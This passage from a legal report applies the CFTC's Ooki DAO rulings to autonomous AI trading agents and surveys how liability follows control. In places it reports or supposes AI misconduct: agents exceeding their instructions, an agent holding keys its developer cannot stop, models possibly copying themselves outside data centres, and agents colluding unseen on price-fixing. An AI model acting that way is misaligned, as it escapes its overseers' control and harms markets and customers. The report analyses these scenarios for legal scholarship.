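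Both courts were ruling on motions to dismiss, so they assumed the plaintiffs' facts were true and decided only whether the claims could continue. Neither ordered a token holder to pay anything. In the Lido case, Judge Chhabria allowed the parties to start gathering evidence, and in January 2025 the law firm Susman Godfrey asked to help lead the case for the investors, according to Law360's *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023). Lawyers' summaries sometimes make these rulings sound more final than they are. Matsumura and Hopkins refer to "findings" that institutional investors were general partners in Lido DAO, and the title of Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* includes the phrase "Token Holders Face Liability".

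### Enforcing the judgment against Ooki DAO

The order to remove Ooki's website had some effect. The Lido forum proposal, written about a year after the judgment, reported successful takedowns of Ooki's web infrastructure. The proposal was meant to persuade token holders to pay for a defence, and stressing the consequences of a default helped its case, but the claim is plausible because the order applied directly to web companies.

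People who know how to send instructions to a smart contract can do so without the website, unless someone with the administrator keys pauses the contract. The takedowns are therefore evidence that the public lost an easy way to reach the protocol, but not that trading stopped.

Collecting the penalty was a separate problem, because token holders controlled the treasury and the judgment did not order anyone to release funds from it. If the token holders refused to vote for payment, the CFTC would have to find another way to get the treasury's funds or pursue members individually.

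### How groups limit their members' liability

A DAO can avoid much of this uncertainty by adopting a recognised legal form, which lawyers call a "wrapper". Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since 2021. A second Wyoming law, in force since July 2024, created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association for groups of at least 100 members. Such an association can run a business but cannot pay its members dividends. Under both forms, membership alone does not make a person liable for the group's debts.

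Ooki DAO would have had to change to use the nonprofit form, as the CFTC said it had distributed revenue to its members. For DAOs without a wrapper, Matsumura and Hopkins suggest that holders could keep their tokens in a limited liability entity of their own. They also recommend insurance, including a product that their firm, Fenwick, developed.

A wrapper would protect someone like Mersinger's holder A, whose only connection with a violation is a vote on something else, but it would give founders much less protection. bZeroX was a limited liability company the whole time it ran the protocol, and the CFTC still held Bean and Kistner personally liable for its violations because they controlled it.

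## Applying the court's reasoning to AI agents

Judge Orrick's orders do not mention AI, but they bear on AI agents because the Ooki protocol carried out trades that no human had individually approved, as AI agents can. Some lawyers and scholars conclude from DAOs that existing law already makes it possible to find the people behind autonomous software, so AI agents need no legal status of their own. Others conclude that if a DAO can be a legal person (anything that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name), an AI system might become one too.

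### The argument that existing law is enough

Ooki DAO was hard to hold liable because it had no office, no officers and mostly anonymous members. Judge Orrick still found someone liable by asking who controlled the administrator keys. A company that blames its AI agent for an illegal trade would seem to be in a weaker position than the DAO, because it chose the agent, gave it money and can usually switch it off.

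Chanté Eliaszadeh, founder of the law firm Astraea Counsel, applies Ooki directly to AI agents. She told the news outlet Sandmark that "the test for liability will usually follow control" (Jaupi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Move Money*). She starts from the E-SIGN Act, a federal law that recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents". In practice, she said, this usually makes users responsible for what their AI agents do, especially if those users have removed the need for human approval. But the company that deployed the agent could be liable if a corrupted data feed made it malfunction, and the developer could be liable if it marketed the agent for autonomous trading and the agent failed in a foreseeable way.

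Companies are trying to use contracts to settle who is liable for an AI agent's actions. Coinbase offers a toolkit that lets AI agents hold cryptocurrency and make transactions, and its terms state that the agents' actions "are not acts of Coinbase". Such a clause may divide losses between Coinbase and its customers, but it would not bind a regulator, which never agreed to it.

Claimants in other disputes about AI have also sought to hold companies responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a judge in the same federal district as the Ooki case allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. In November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation, alleging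 that OpenAI had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can be liable in negligence even if nobody could have predicted what its agent would do, because foreseeability in negligence law depends on the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so a company that deploys an agent should expect harm of that kind.

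The argument is weaker on whether existing law is clear. The law firm Skadden (2022) called the CFTC's claims against Ooki's voting token holders a "novel approach" to individual liability. Felix Shipkevich, a law professor at Hofstra University, told Sandmark that current laws do not adequately cover AI agents that make financial decisions, and that lawmakers may need to write new laws. However, new rules for AI trading would not require a new legal status for AI, because they could add to the duties of the companies that offer it.

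A more practical difficulty, according to Blycha and colleagues, is that the technical protocols AI agents use to identify themselves can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified persons. This would keep liability with humans and companies, but they concede that finding them may be hard. Ooki supports that concern, since the CFTC could identify only two token holders, both of whom it already knew as the founders.

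### The argument that an AI system could become a legal person

The law does not require a legal person to have a mind or a body. Companies qualify, and the CEA also counts trusts and associations as persons. In announcing its victory, the CFTC (2023) stressed that the court had held Ooki DAO to be a "person" under the statute, even though nobody had registered it. If an AI system took over a DAO's decisions, the DAO would still have the same treasury, customers and contracts. It would seem arbitrary for the law to stop treating it as a person just because software now made the decisions.

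Brown, Dahdal and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization and AI Legal Personhood*, take this idea further. They imagine an "AI DAO", which an AI system fully controls, although they acknowledge that nobody has developed one yet. They begin with DAOs that have registered as limited liability companies under the laws of Wyoming, Tennessee or Utah, which make such a DAO a legal person either expressly or by implication. The abstract of *Decentralized Autonomous Organization and AI Legal Personhood* lists three ways to get from there to an AI system:

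1. A court could interpret the statutory definition of a legal person to include an AI DAO.
2. The law could treat the DAO and the AI that fully controls it as the same entity.
3. The AI could gain personhood by exercising the DAO's rights and duties.

The first is the most promising because it relies on existing statutory wording. But it would most naturally make the organisation a person, and giving the AI separate personhood would require a further step.

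The other two are hard to reconcile with how the law treats humans who run companies. Bean and Kistner were the only members of bZeroX and controlled it completely, yet the CFTC treated the company and the two men as three separate parties. Similarly, a director who signs contracts for a company does not become the company. An AI system running a registered DAO might get many of the practical benefits of personhood, such as the use of property and contracts, without any court having to decide whether the AI is a person.

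The abstract relies on company statutes and does not mention Ooki. This is sensible because a legislature can grant legal status to anything, whereas Ooki DAO had its status only because people had joined it. Scholars appear to have made little direct use of Ooki in the debate about AI. Eliaszadeh applies the case by name, but she is a practising lawyer who was speaking to a journalist. Blycha and colleagues instead cite the Air Canada and Workday cases to support the point that deployers are responsible for their systems.

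### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose an AI agent offers leveraged cryptocurrency trades to ordinary customers in the United States without registering, as Ooki DAO did. Whether the CFTC can find a defendant depends on who is behind the agent. The table applies the tests from Judge Orrick's orders to four versions of this case. These versions and their results are this report's own analysis and do not come from a court or the writers above.

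| Test | One company runs the agent | A DAO controls the agent's keys by vote | The agent holds its own keys and nobody can alter it | Several AI agents cooperate with no human member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more persons | Not needed, because a company is already a person | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Consent to join | Not needed | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Common purpose | Not needed | Pass | Fail | Fail, because no persons share the purpose |
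| Control | The company | The token holders | Nobody after release | The agents, unless their owners can intervene |
| Notice | Serve the company | Use the DAO's website and forum | No defendant to notify | No defendant to notify, though owners may be reachable |
| Remedy | Order the company to stop and pay | Order the DAO to stop and pay | Orders to web hosts may still help | Orders to web hosts or owners may still help |

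The first row largely determines the next two. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that Ooki's token holders were persons. The law of associations can combine existing persons into a single defendant, but it has no rule by which a non-person could become a person.

A single company that runs an AI agent is in the position bZeroX held before August 2021. The company is a "person" under the CEA, so the CFTC does not need to rely on the law of associations. The CFTC can also point to technical evidence of control. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes permission rules that check each transaction an agent attempts, for example against a spending limit or an expiry date. A company that sets those rules has power over the agent, much as bZeroX had power over its protocol.

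The court's reasoning is harder to apply when an AI agent starts offering illegal trades on its own initiative. Ooki's software followed fixed steps, so the people who controlled it could know what it would do. The provision on off-exchange trading makes it unlawful for "any person" to offer or execute certain transactions, and its text does not mention intent. The CFTC could therefore argue that a company executes whatever trades its agent makes. The company could reply that it never offered these trades, a defence Judge Orrick did not have to consider.

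A DAO that holds the keys to an AI agent is the case closest to Ooki, and it passes every test. In June 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the DAO's power to change the code and suspend trading, not on approval of each transaction. Token holders might argue that they control an AI agent less closely than a fixed program, because it can change its strategy faster than they can vote. That would not help them much against the court's reasoning, though it would be a reasonable point about blame for a particular trade.

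AI agents might also hold some of the DAO's tokens. Xia and colleagues discuss agents that take part in blockchain governance. If at least two token holders are humans or companies, the DAO still has enough persons to be an association. If only one is, the DAO is no longer an association, but the CFTC can sue that holder directly.

### An agent that nobody can alter

Whoever has a blockchain account's private key normally controls the account. Xia and colleagues describe a technical standard that allows accounts to accept other kinds of keys, including keys generated inside a sealed part of a computer processor. If the developer of an AI agent could neither read such a key nor change the agent's code, the agent could sign transactions that the developer could not prevent.

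A plaintiff could not use Judge Orrick's reasoning to identify a defendant here. He allowed the CFTC to sue Ooki DAO for its "use of Keys to control and govern the Protocol", but in this case no person uses the keys, and there is no group that anyone could have joined.

The people who built and released the agent could still be sued for what they did beforehand. The CFTC could pursue them for advertising illegal trades or running a website for customers, but it would have a much harder case if they had only published the code.

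*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) contrasts with Ooki because it concerned software that nobody could change. Users of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, challenged the Treasury's sanctions on it. The Treasury had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts were not "property" under the statute, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer Tornado Cash*. 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) summarises the court's reasoning that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody, including the creators, could own or control these contracts because nobody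 could change or remove them.

Eliaszadeh places AI agents "somewhere in the middle" between Ooki and a ruling on immutable contracts that matches *Van Loon*. For an agent that trades through decentralised finance, she would ask whether the deployer, the website operator or the governance token holders had control, and how the losses happened. Those questions are useful, but the two cases address different issues. *Van Loon* decided what the Treasury could block as property, not who is liable for harm that software causes. A person can be liable for releasing something that no one can now control.

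An AI agent may also be easier to stop than an immutable smart contract. Ethereum's network keeps a contract available without relying on any one company, whereas an AI agent may depend on a cloud provider for the computers it runs on. A court order to that provider could then shut the agent down even if nobody can edit its code. This advantage may not last. Blycha and colleagues cite research Anthropic published in October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

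### A group made up only of AI agents

Several AI agents could closely resemble Ooki DAO if they traded under a common name, shared a treasury and made decisions by vote. They would still fail the first part of the association test, because a court could not count them as members until someone had established that they were persons. Using Ooki to prove that they are persons would therefore be circular.

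The strongest response is Judge Orrick's remark that "someone must be responsible", but that remark was about fairness, which was only one part of his test, and he applied the test to a group whose members he had already found to be persons. A judge who wanted to hold someone responsible could choose the humans or companies that deployed the agents.

Those owners would not necessarily form an association either. Suppose ten companies each deploy an agent, and the agents begin to cooperate without telling anyone. The companies are persons, but they have not agreed to join one another. Blycha and colleagues worry that agents from different organisations could pursue a shared goal by unlawful means such as price-fixing. A group whose only purpose was price-fixing would also fail California's requirement of a lawful purpose, although the federal definition has no such requirement. If the companies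 were not an association, the CFTC would have to show what each one did.

Legal notice is supposed to give a party the chance to present its objections. Software that is not a legal person cannot be a party, even if it monitors a forum and might read the notice sooner than Ooki's token holders did. Serving one agent's owner might not be enough to notify a group either. In the December order, Judge Orrick discussed a California gang case that required the person served to have enough standing in the group for the news to reach it. He found that Bean and Kistner had that standing because they had created the protocol and handed it over. The owner of one agent among ten would not have a comparable position.

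The court would also have fewer grounds for jurisdiction over an organisation with no human members. The CFTC alleged that Ooki DAO offered its protocol to users in the United States, and that its token holders voted and its founders acted for it there. Only the link to American users would remain. That might be enough, since the court could consider foreseeable consequences in the country, but there would still have to be a defendant.

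### Other ways to reach the people behind an agent

The CEA's three routes to secondary liability, which Mersinger preferred to liability based on voting, are also hard to apply when an AI agent makes the illegal trades. Control-person liability applies to someone who controls a "person" that has violated the statute. An AI agent is not on the statute's list of persons, so its owner could argue that there was no violator to control. This objection does not apply if a DAO or company committed the violation by using the agent. The CFTC can then try to hold the people in control liable, but it must also prove bad faith or knowing inducement.

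The rule on principals and agents has a similar gap. It covers the acts of an "official, agent, or other person", and "other person" implies that the agent is a person too. An AI agent is therefore not clearly an agent in this legal sense.

Aiding and abetting requires an underlying violation as well as knowledge and intent. Someone who deliberately released an AI agent to run an illegal exchange might have the required knowledge and intent, but a customer who told an ordinary trading agent to "make money" probably would not.

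The same section of the CEA also covers a person who wilfully causes an act that would be a violation if that person had performed it directly. This wording does not appear to require that another person carry out the act, so it could apply to someone who uses an AI agent as a tool. It would not cover a developer who was only careless. For a company that runs its own agent, the simplest approach is still to treat the agent's trades as the company's own acts, much as Judge Orrick treated the protocol's trades as Ooki DAO's.

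### The CFTC's work on autonomous agents in 2026

The CFTC's new Innovation Advisory Committee first met on 20 August 2026 to discuss crypto assets, AI and prediction markets, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). Chairman Michael Selig said at the meeting that he would direct his staff to quickly propose crypto market rules under the agency's existing powers if the CLARITY Act, a pending bill on digital assets, did not advance.

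In September, the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables and scheduled the first, on AI and "agentic finance", for 28 October. Agentic finance means trading or other financial activity that AI systems carry out with little human involvement. In 2022, Mersinger had suggested a roundtable before the CFTC held people liable for voting in a DAO. With AI agents, the agency has at least opened the general topic to public discussion.

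EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported that one of the two sessions on the agenda was about whether the CFTC's rules apply when autonomous agents carry out transactions for market participants, and how they could be applied. This wording implies that each agent acts for someone, which fits an agent run by a company or a DAO much better than one that holds its own keys.

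Selig promised a "grounded" approach that would take account of the risks and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. A headline in the trade publication Risk.net, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, suggests he intends to go beyond discussion. Rules on how firms govern their AI systems could make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent, but would not necessarily establish who is liable when it breaks the law.

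John Lothian News reported that some in the industry want technical safeguards such as "formal verification", which means proving mathematically that code is correct. Xia and colleagues explain that this can work for a bot with fixed rules, but current proof systems cannot verify a large language model in the same way. Even a successful proof would show only that the software meets its specification. Ooki DAO's protocol was designed to offer the trades that the CFTC said were illegal, so the agency's case did not depend on a bug.
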